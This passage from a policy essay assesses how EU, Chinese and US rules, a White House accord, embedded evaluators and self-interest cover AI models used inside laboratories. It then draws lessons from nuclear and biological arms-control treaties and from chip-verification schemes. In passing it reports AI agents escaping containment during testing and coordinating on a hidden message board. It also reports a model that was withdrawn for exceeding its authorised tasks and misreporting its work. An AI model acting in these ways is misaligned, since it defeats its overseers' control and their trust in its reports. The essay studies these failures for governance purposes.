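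### The European rules

The European Union can impose much larger penalties, but it is unclear how far its rules cover internal models. The AI Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service in the EU "for own use". But its duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper cite a passage in the Act's preamble that treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. On that reading, most internal models with tools and permissions would fall under the Act. Delaney and colleagues say only that the rules arguably cover internal use. An American company could also argue that a model used solely by its staff in San Francisco is not in service in the EU.

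The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers can comply. Companies that sign it agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including the model's ability to automate AI research. They must guard against employees stealing a model and against models copying themselves or sabotaging other work. They must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, even if they never released the model involved. But the detailed reports, with test results and descriptions of what a model can do, are due only when the model goes on the market. For a purely internal model, the European AI Office mainly gets a high-level description of the company's procedures. Signing is optional, and Meta declined when the code came out in 2025.

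Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue the limit would be $1.5 billion, large enough for managers to take seriously. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, but the company could still run it elsewhere. The Commission can demand safety measures if its own evaluation raises serious concern about a large-scale risk. This power is probably the closest that any of these laws comes to changing what happens inside a laboratory.

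The Act excludes purely military and national security systems no matter who builds them, even if the builder is a company whose civilian models stay under the Act. California's law has a similar but smaller exclusion, because its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity by the federal government. Both laws therefore offer little protection against deliberate harm by the exempt powers.

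### Chinese rules on unreleased models

China regulates public AI services more tightly than the United States does, but its main rules do not cover models used only inside a laboratory. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. A Chinese laboratory may need a security assessment and a government filing before it launches a chatbot, but these measures do not require either for a model that only its own engineers use.

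China's 2023 rules on ethics review do apply to research. An organisation whose AI research touches on sensitive ethical questions must have a committee review it, and outside experts must conduct a second review if the work falls into a category on a government list. The list includes highly autonomous decision-making systems for uses that could endanger safety or health. It doesn't name general-purpose models, so a laboratory could train a very capable one and reasonably conclude that the second review was unnecessary.

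China's other measures are voluntary. Its national safety framework from September 2025 discusses people losing control of AI, but only as guidance. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a set of safety commitments.

Written rules may matter less in China because the government can stop a company even when no rule covers the case. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of the financial company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. Chinese officials could presumably halt a training run as abruptly, but they would first have to know about the danger. Foreigners cannot tell how closely Beijing watches internal models, so American officials cannot count on Chinese domestic controls when they decide what to leave out of an agreement.

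### The vetting order

The US federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on AI and security. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026), the order directs the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to design a classified test for advanced hacking ability. The government then invites the developer of any model that reaches the test's threshold to provide access for up to 30 days before release.

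The developer can refuse, since the order rules out compulsory licensing. Another legal summary, Alston Privacy's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, notes that this applies to both developing and distributing models. The arrangement was also hard for outsiders to judge. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the government had still not published the testing framework it finished in August.

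For internal risk, timing is the bigger problem. OpenAI used GPT-4 in-house for about six months before releasing it, according to Delaney and colleagues. Thirty days of government access at the end of such a period would have missed the first five months, and a model that a company never released would never be reviewed. The test also concerns hacking, so it might not flag a model that is only moderately good at hacking but deceives the people supervising it.

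The government does have stronger powers. Ten days later, a Commerce Department export order led Anthropic to take two models offline. But officials used those powers to keep models away from foreigners, and nothing requires them to use them when a laboratory's own agents misbehave.

### The White House accord

After the Hugging Face attack, the administration turned to the companies' internal practices. On 29 September Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to judge whether the controls work, and a board committee to consider the auditor's reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the accord as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps" into law over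 time.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it and that Congress was at an impasse over legislation that might have provided one. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That summary is a little harsher than the text, but it matches what Trump said that day about never stifling the technology.

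The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed to. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

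The controls are aimed at the right problem. According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". OpenAI's agents accessed systems in unexpected ways in July, while the company was testing them. If the companies apply the controls to training and testing as well as to finished products, the accord could do more than the vetting order to address internal failures.

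Much then depends on the auditors, whom the companies will hire. Patrick Sullivan, who works for the audit firm A-LIGN, argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that the accord needs rules for auditors too. Without them, audit firms that do the work properly could lose business to those that don't. An auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient, and the companies have not agreed on a common standard that would expose a lenient audit.

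### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Anthropic and OpenAI have also let in evaluators with no connection to the accord. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees'. METR decides what to publish, though Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

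In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. The agreed scope may matter more than the redactions, since agreed terms had already kept METR and Redwood Research from examining OpenAI's safeguards after the Hugging Face attack.

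These arrangements directly address the lack of information that Kwon and Casper describe. Someone who can see what the company's employees see can look at a model months before its release, follow it as it changes and ask why a monitoring alert went unanswered. This is probably a better way to find out that something is wrong than anything in the state laws.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave, and their agency can order it to stop a dangerous practice, while METR can only publish its findings. Companies do care about critical reports, which might embarrass them, alarm their investors or bring in the government. A report would be less effective if the danger were urgent, or if the company had already decided that stopping would hurt it more than the bad publicity.

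### The Astra decision and the self-interest argument

The companies may need less supervision than this suggests. A laboratory that loses control of a powerful model may lose its customers and business, and in the worst case its managers would die with everyone else. Governments have nothing to gain from such a loss of control either. On this view, a treaty should focus on actors who want to cause harm and leave preventing accidents to those who would suffer from them.

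OpenAI gave this argument some support on 28 September, when it cancelled the planned October launch of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had expected a major improvement over the previous model, especially in working without human help. OpenAI cancelled the launch because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said that it did worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised tasks and at reporting truthfully what it had done (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

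No law required this, and the company gave up sales to do it. The next day Sam Altman said on television that OpenAI was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Read the deal*, 2026). Together with the training pauses that followed its agents' escapes, the decision shows that a leading developer will sometimes sacrifice sales and progress for safety.

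OpenAI's decision to cancel a release is weaker evidence about internal risk. The company had already trained and tested the model, so any danger from running it in-house had already arisen. It also had commercial reasons to hold the model back, since business customers would not want a product that exceeded its permissions and misreported its work. And it had a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the market by November, so it lost perhaps a month or two.

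The main weakness of self-interest is that a developer bears only part of the harm. Suppose a company worth V is considering a step that would add G to its value if all goes well, while a catastrophe, with probability q, would destroy the company. Holding back would cost it C in business lost to rivals. Going ahead is worth (1 − q)G − qV to the company, so on average it does better by going ahead whenever

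q < (G + C)/(G + V).

Suppose V is $1 trillion, G is $50 billion and C is zero. The company would then accept a risk of up to about 5 percent. Suppose also that the same step would bring society as a whole $200 billion in benefits, but a catastrophe would do $20 trillion in damage. Society should then accept a risk of only up to about 1 percent. If the risk is between those two figures, a rational, well-informed company would take a gamble that is bad for society as a whole.

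Fear of being overtaken widens the gap. If holding back would cost the company $100 billion, it would accept a risk of about 14 percent. If it also underestimated the risk by half, it would go ahead at a true risk of nearly 29 percent.

Managers in a hurry can easily make mistakes of that kind. Duball cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face attack, and that executives pushed for faster testing without the proper checks. Nobody there wanted the attack to happen, but wanting to avoid a disaster did not keep them from misjudging the danger.

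Money matters less if the catastrophe would kill everyone, because the managers would be risking their own lives. But each manager risks only one life of their own for a chance at wealth and fame, while the decision also endangers about eight billion people who have no say in it. Even a manager who cares only about survival may go ahead if they expect a more reckless rival to build the same thing anyway.

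Governments answer for whole populations, so their interests are broader than those of companies. But only about 4 percent of the world's people live in the United States and 17 percent in China, so a government that counted only its own citizens would ignore most of the victims of a global disaster. A government may also fear losing to a rival more than it fears accidents. On the day he signed the accord, Trump said that the race with China had no second place, and explained his reluctance to cooperate: "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?"

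Legal liability can make companies pay for more of the harm they cause. It can also apply to internal models. A class action over the Hugging Face attack accused OpenAI of breaking California's computer fraud law, and the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying that its agents acted on their own. Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". If the courts side with the plaintiffs, companies will have a stronger reason to contain their agents during tests. But the threat of liability is weakest for the largest disasters, because a court cannot collect more than a company owns and no lawsuit would be possible after human extinction.

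The third premise therefore holds up fairly well. Existing safeguards probably lower the risk, mainly by making it more likely that someone notices a problem in time to fix it. They work best on a company that already wants to be careful. If a company decided to run a dangerous model internally despite the warnings, no official in Washington, Sacramento or Brussels would have a clear legal power to stop it, and the US government would have no reliable way to learn that a Chinese laboratory had done the same.

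| Safeguard | Does it reach internal models? | Is it binding? | Can it halt development? | Does it apply in both countries? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, through plans, summaries and incident reports | Yes, but each company writes its own plan | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | Yes, with the same weakness | No | No |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably, but with less detailed reporting | The Act is; the Code binds only its signatories | Not directly, though the Commission can demand safety measures | Only to companies active in the EU |
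| Chinese rules | The 2023 measures do not; ethics review covers some research | Yes | Not under the 2023 measures, though the state could intervene | China only |
| June 2026 vetting order | Only in the last 30 days before release | No | No | United States only |
| White House accord | Yes, if companies apply the controls to training and testing | No | Only if the company decides to | United States only |
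| Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Yes | Only as far as their agreements with the companies go | No | United States only |
| Liability | Yes, once someone has suffered harm | Yes | Rarely, and probably too late | Under separate national laws |
| Self-interest | Yes | No | Yes, if the developer sees the danger and chooses to stop | Yes |

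## Nuclear and biological precedents, and whether a partial regime can grow

An agreement that restricted only outsiders might still help with the danger inside the leading programs if it later expanded to cover them. Nuclear and biological weapons agreements offer some evidence on whether this happens, because several of them required very little of the strongest powers.

### A treaty for everyone but five

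The best-known example is the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which took effect in 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (text published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, UNODA). Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. They promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries make them.

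All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. They must also accept safeguards, which are inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to bombs. The five armed powers do not have to accept these inspections. Article VI requires every member to negotiate "in good faith" towards ending the arms race and disarming, but it sets no deadline and no maximum number of warheads, so an armed state could double its arsenal without clearly breaking the treaty.

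The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably did a lot to keep the number of nuclear powers down. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared there might be 15 or 20 by 1975, and today there are nine. People generally credit the treaty with some of this, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. But India, Israel and Pakistan built weapons without signing it, and North Korea signed but later left. American promises to defend countries such as Japan and West Germany also helped limit the number of nuclear powers.

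Having fewer nuclear-armed states also reduces the number of pairs that could unintentionally start a nuclear war with each other. Nine states make 36 pairs, while 20 would make 190. But the most dangerous pair, the United States and the Soviet Union, would have existed either way.

Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 would end in nuclear war at one in three or higher (Finke, 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). The crisis came before the treaty, but nothing in the treaty would have prevented a similar one. In November 1979 American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training exercise into the live system. In September 1983 Soviet satellites reported sunlight on clouds as five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that the alarm was false.

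Safeguards could not have helped in either case, because they cover civilian nuclear material, not warning systems. The superpowers handled this danger separately, through a 1963 hotline and a 1971 agreement to warn each other of accidents with nuclear weapons. The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 looks more like these two arrangements than like the NPT.

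### Terrorists and civilian material

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, from April 2004, is closer to a protocol against non-state actors. It requires every state to ban these actors from acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, to control exports, and to secure dangerous materials on its own territory. It does not limit the weapons programs of the Council's five permanent members, the same five armed powers.

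The resolution came shortly after A. Q. Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's nuclear weapons program, was exposed for selling uranium enrichment equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Khan's network grew out of a state program, so it made sense to require states to guard what they had.

Many countries passed new laws because of Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, but its effect on terrorism is hard to measure, since no terrorist group had a nuclear weapon before then either. The committee that oversees it reads governments' reports and has no power to inspect. In 2010, world leaders still thought it necessary to call for the resolution's full implementation, according to the Stanley Center, an American policy institute.

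The anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 show how hard it can be to separate outsiders from insiders. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory sent them, though a later National Research Council review found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove this. If the FBI was right, the attacker was legally a non-state actor, but he had the spores because he worked for a leading government program.

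Four Nuclear Security Summits were held between 2010 and 2016 to keep bomb material away from terrorists. Thirteen countries got rid of all their weapons-usable material after the summits began, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Former US senator Sam Nunn, quoted in Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 20 No. 2*, said that the number of countries with such material fell from 52 in 1992 to 24 by the last summit.

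But most of the material was never on the agenda. *Bridging the Military Nuclear Materials Gap*, Lugar and Bieniawski's report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), put the world's stock of weapons-usable uranium and plutonium at more than 1,800 tonnes. About 1,500 tonnes of this, or 83 percent, was military material outside international security standards, which covered only the remaining 300 tonnes or so. The gap was wider for highly enriched uranium, only 2 to 3 percent of which was in civilian hands, according to The Intercept's *Obama's Nuclear Security Summit Overlooks 98 Percent of the World's Bomb-Ready Uranium* (2016).

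Nunn, who helped found NTI, had complained earlier that a system covering only 15 percent of the material, as was then estimated, "won't protect against catastrophic nuclear terrorism" (NTI's *Sam Nunn, Richard Lugar and Des Browne Launch Initiative*). This is a little too harsh, because the risk is not proportional to the amount of material. A thief needs only enough for one bomb and will look for the weakest guards, and a university reactor is usually easier to enter than an army depot. The summits may therefore have removed much more than 17 percent of the danger of theft.

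Still, military sites are not always well guarded. In 2007 the US Air Force flew six nuclear-armed missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana without knowing it. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters cut through the fences at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and reached the building where the United States stores much of its weapons-grade uranium.

### A ban that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans every member from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments in charge of the treaty's official records, secretly expanded its biological weapons program anyway.

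In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a large industrial city in the Urals, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected a leak within a year, but the Biological Weapons Convention gave it no right to inspect the laboratory. The United States could ask Moscow for an explanation or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

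President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992, thirteen years after the leak. The biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues then showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. They estimated that less than a gram of spores might have caused all the deaths.

The leak is probably the closest of these cases to a loss of control inside an AI laboratory, since it was an accident in a secret program run by one of the strongest powers. It also suggests that ending exemptions, as their critics want, may not be enough. If the United States and China both signed a ban on dangerous AI development but neither could check the other's compliance, the ban might do no more than this one did. It could even do some harm if a government that kept its promise assumed the other was keeping it too.

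Governments spent much of the 1990s discussing inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention. According to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against them because it feared losing trade secrets. The United States rejected the draft inspection agreement in 2001, and the convention still has no inspectors. AI companies would have the same worry about foreign inspectors reading their training code.

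### Partial agreements that grew

Asking every country to accept full control from the start can also fail. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities in every country. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, one of which concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The NPT required much less of the great powers, and it now has 191 members.

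Nuclear inspections started small as well. Belfield points out that the IAEA's first safeguards applied only to research reactors and small power reactors, and that the agency introduced its standard inspection agreement about thirteen years after its founding. Its inspectors now monitor more than 700 facilities.

The armed powers accepted some inspections themselves. West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries complained that safeguards would burden their nuclear companies but not American ones, so in 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American civilian facilities to the IAEA. All five armed powers eventually signed agreements of this kind. The agreements are voluntary and do not limit nuclear weapons, and each government leaves out anything connected with national security. The IAEA inspects only a few of the eligible sites because it prefers to spend its money on countries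 that might be building a first bomb.

The superpowers agreed to real limits in treaties separate from the NPT. On the day the NPT opened for signature in 1968, President Johnson announced that the United States and the Soviet Union would begin talks about their missiles. A 1972 agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers. The 1991 START treaty limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, which required each to give up more than 4,000 warheads. Hundreds of on-site inspections followed in the treaty's first few years.

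After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States and Russia also worked together to secure and reduce Russia's stock of bomb material, as *Improving Nuclear Security* (2021) describes. Russia eventually diluted 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium into fuel for American power plants. By then the two governments had negotiated over nuclear weapons for decades, and their specialists knew how to talk to each other.

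It is much less clear that the NPT caused any of this. The world had fewer than 40,000 nuclear warheads when the treaty took effect and about 70,000 in 1986. The superpowers agreed to cuts because each feared the other's missiles and both were spending enormous sums on their own. Their early agreements also relied on each side checking the other with its own satellites and spies, rather than on the IAEA's methods.

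Hatz's review also includes the argument that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and saw a shared interest in keeping nuclear weapons from other countries. The balance between the leaders came before the controls on outsiders, which reverses the usual account of those controls as the first step. The United States and China have no such settled balance in AI, and each still hopes to get ahead. An agreement about outsiders may be possible even so, but it would not have the same basis.

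### How an exemption becomes permanent

Under Article VIII of the NPT, any of the five recognized nuclear powers can block an amendment. The other members once had some leverage, because the treaty required them to decide after 25 years whether to renew it. In 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely, so they could no longer threaten to let it expire if the nuclear powers refused to disarm.

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) still meet every few years to review it. The May 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, and a nuclear-armed member was involved in each deadlock. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reports that the United States blocked agreement in 2015 and Russia did so in 2022. In 2026, it reports, the United States insisted on criticism of Iran that Iran would not accept. Chatham House's *Global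 cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the treaty's five nuclear-armed members for refusing to discuss disarmament seriously.

Limits on the leaders can also lapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) says the two sides reportedly had an informal understanding not to do anything drastic for six months. President Trump wanted a three-way treaty with Russia and China, but China resisted, partly because its arsenal is much smaller, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026). A country that is behind has little reason to accept a limit that keeps it behind, and China could make the same argument about AI.

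An unequal agreement can also weaken the controls on outsiders. India refused to sign the NPT, which it considered discriminatory, and tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons altogether, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. In AI, excluded countries could respond by refusing to police their companies or by building up their own laboratories. Some foreign developers have already used the June 2026 American export order on Anthropic's models in their marketing.

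It is harder to show that a partial agreement would make people think the problem is solved. Few people who see fifty world leaders at a summit on nuclear terrorism would guess that the agenda barely covers military material, which makes up most of the total. A signing ceremony on AI and terrorism could mislead people in the same way, and legislators might then be less willing to spend time on what happens inside the laboratories. But no one can show that governments would have done more about military material without the summits.

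Whether a partial regime is a first step or a substitute depends a good deal on how governments write it. An agreement that restricts only outsiders could expire after, say, three years, so members would have to decide at each renewal whether it should also cover the leaders. Finke considers a fixed term for agreements that limit frontier AI, and warns that developers could spend the last months preparing to rush ahead. That would matter much less if the leading developers were exempt, because they would have no limit to wait out. The bigger risk is that the agreement would lapse, ending even its modest restrictions on outsiders.

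### Two designs that include the leaders

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, have drafted a treaty to halt development towards it. The treaty would begin with the leaders, the United States and China. They would form a council in which each had a veto, and both would ban any training run of more than 10^24 computing operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission.

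The limit is low. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, which is twenty times the limit. The prototype behind most of the attack on Hugging Face would almost certainly have been illegal to train.

Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a declared facility where inspectors could monitor them. One H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second. Sixteen of them at full speed would reach 10^22 operations in about a week, but someone cheating with an undeclared cluster of that size would need two years to reach 10^24.

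Better training methods would shorten the training time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, a model that once took 10^24 operations to train would take about 3.7 × 10^22, and the same 16 chips could train it in under a month. The draft therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer. This may be its most intrusive provision, since governments would have to interview researchers and decide which ideas they may work on.

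In this design, controls on countries outside the coalition protect the halt. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. The coalition would therefore refuse to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to nonmembers. MIRI argues in a separate post that this could work without every country's agreement, because the Dutch firm ASML makes all the most advanced lithography machines and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the leading chips. Members would get access to shared computing for approved uses. Nonmembers would face import bans on their AI services and, if they pursued superintelligence, sanctions and eventually sabotage.

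Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for the halt does not exist. They also accept that it would give up useful technology, end the American lead and create surveillance powers that a government could abuse. Part of their 2025 design is now out of date. They wanted to stop before anyone trained a system that could do much of AI research by itself, because once one existed, governments would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones. AI agents already do some of that research, so a halt agreed now would probably need at least some controls on running models.

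Belfield, of the University of Cambridge, proposes letting AI development continue under supervision. Governments would require a risk assessment before each very large training run, and might eventually require government approval as well. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would set common standards and later audit data centres. A Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to cooperate, because members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. A country that stockpiled chips and then left would fall behind, because new generations of chips quickly make old ones uncompetitive.

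This agreement would cover American laboratories, unlike a regime that exempts the leading programs. But Belfield expects China to stay outside the agency because of the general rivalry, Chinese anger about export controls and American fear of spies. Chinese programs would then have trouble buying chips but would have no international safety rules to follow. That was easier to accept in 2024 than it is now that the best Chinese models are only months behind. Belfield also acknowledges that critics could accuse the agreement of creating an "unfair divide", as they did with the NPT.

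MIRI's design addresses the danger of losing control of AI inside a laboratory more completely than Belfield's, because it limits both leading countries. It is easier to imagine governments adopting Belfield's, at least among American allies, and it could begin with steps that several of them were already taking when he wrote. Both would be much harder to negotiate than a protocol against terrorists.

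### Inspecting outsiders and inspecting rivals

An agreement about outsiders could still make larger agreements easier, because some of the tools are the same. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) distinguishes finding AI chips from checking what they are doing.

Finding the chips is useful in both kinds of agreement. A registry that tracks each chip from the factory can reveal that a smuggler has sold chips to a sanctioned country, or that a rival has moved thousands to an undeclared site. Belfield thinks a registry could start with reports from only six companies, including Nvidia, TSMC and the largest cloud providers. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing security cameras. Chips that report their own location would take longer to develop, because anyone who extracted a chip's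 secret key could make it appear to be somewhere else.

A government that only wants to keep chips from outsiders needs to control only who receives them, since outsiders cannot train anything on chips they don't have. A mutual limit would also require verifying how chips are used, which is harder. The United States and China would both keep enormous numbers of chips and would have to show that they were not using them for forbidden training.

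Inspectors could try to account for every hour of each chip's work. A data centre's operator would keep records, inspectors would repeat a sample of the jobs on computers that both sides trusted, and the operator would have to show that the unexplained hours were too few for a forbidden run. A low limit would leave almost no room for error. Suppose the limit were 10^24 operations, which takes about 280,000 hours of H100 time at full speed. A data centre with 100,000 of these chips has 876 million chip-hours in a year, so under that limit its operator would have to account for more than 99.96 percent of them. If the limit were 10^26 operations, about 3 percent could remain unexplained.

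A cruder method is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other but very slow links to the outside. The group could answer users' questions but could not efficiently join other groups in training a large model. This would need only minor changes to existing technology, though inspectors would have to visit. It would not be enough to enforce the limit in MIRI's draft, because 128 H100s at full speed could reach 10^24 operations by themselves in about three months. It would work much better with a higher limit.

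| Tool | Keeping AI from outsiders | Mutual limits on the United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and location tracking | Yes, by revealing smuggling | Yes, if it includes chips they already own |
| Visits to count chips in data centres | Yes, in countries that import chips | Yes, if each country admits the other's inspectors |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Yes, on exported chips | Yes, if the training limit is high enough |
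| Export licences and customer checks | Yes | No |
| Accounting for chip-hours | Seldom needed | Yes |
| Approval of training runs by foreign inspectors | Seldom needed | Yes |
| Interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers | Sometimes | Yes, especially against secret projects |

Most of the tools that are useful only for mutual limits are also among the least ready. Scher and Thiergart think countries could verify many kinds of agreement soon if they allowed enough physical access, but that the great majority of the technical methods need years of research first. Two governments that began by tracking chips to prevent proliferation could fund that research meanwhile. They could also include their own chips in the registry from the start. Otherwise, they would gain experience of inspecting other countries but not of being inspected.

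None of the chip-based tools would show whether a developer was containing its agents properly. An inspector counting chips at OpenAI in June 2026 would not have noticed the agents' message board. To check for that kind of failure, somebody has to see and understand the monitoring records, as METR's staff at Anthropic can. A limit on training makes such failures less dangerous by keeping the models weaker, but it does not make sandboxes more secure.

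### Where the comparison with nuclear weapons fails

Hatz defends comparing AI to nuclear technology, partly because the comparison is useful even when it shows that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. Hatz also collects the usual objections, which are that a nuclear weapon does one thing while AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies lead AI development, that software is hard to detect, that experts disagree about the danger, and that the technology changes quickly.

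Belfield has a good answer to the objection about detection. Training a frontier model takes huge data centres, and many steps in making the chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each type of controlled nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers. But this answer applies only to training. A finished model fits on a hard drive, and a thief who copies it leaves the original in place, so counting the stock can't reveal the theft, though it might if uranium were stolen.

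Deterrence also works differently for AI, because a government has to decide to launch a missile, while AI agents can attack without anyone deciding that they should. Nuclear forces have dangerous accidents too, but a warhead can't try to escape human control, as an AI agent might.

Countries would also know less about what they were exempting under an AI agreement than they did under the nuclear one. By 1970 all five nuclear powers had tested hydrogen bombs, so other countries knew roughly what they were allowing the five to keep. An AI exemption would apply to models that nobody has built yet and whose abilities their own developers cannot predict, so the risk that signatories accepted might be many times larger a few years later.

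A regime that widened as slowly as the nuclear one would also come far too late. START came 23 years after the NPT opened for signature. If governments agreed on controls for outsiders in 2027 and took as long to make deep cuts in the risks from their own programs, they would not make those cuts until 2050. METR expected the companies' ability to stop a rogue deployment to change substantially within months.
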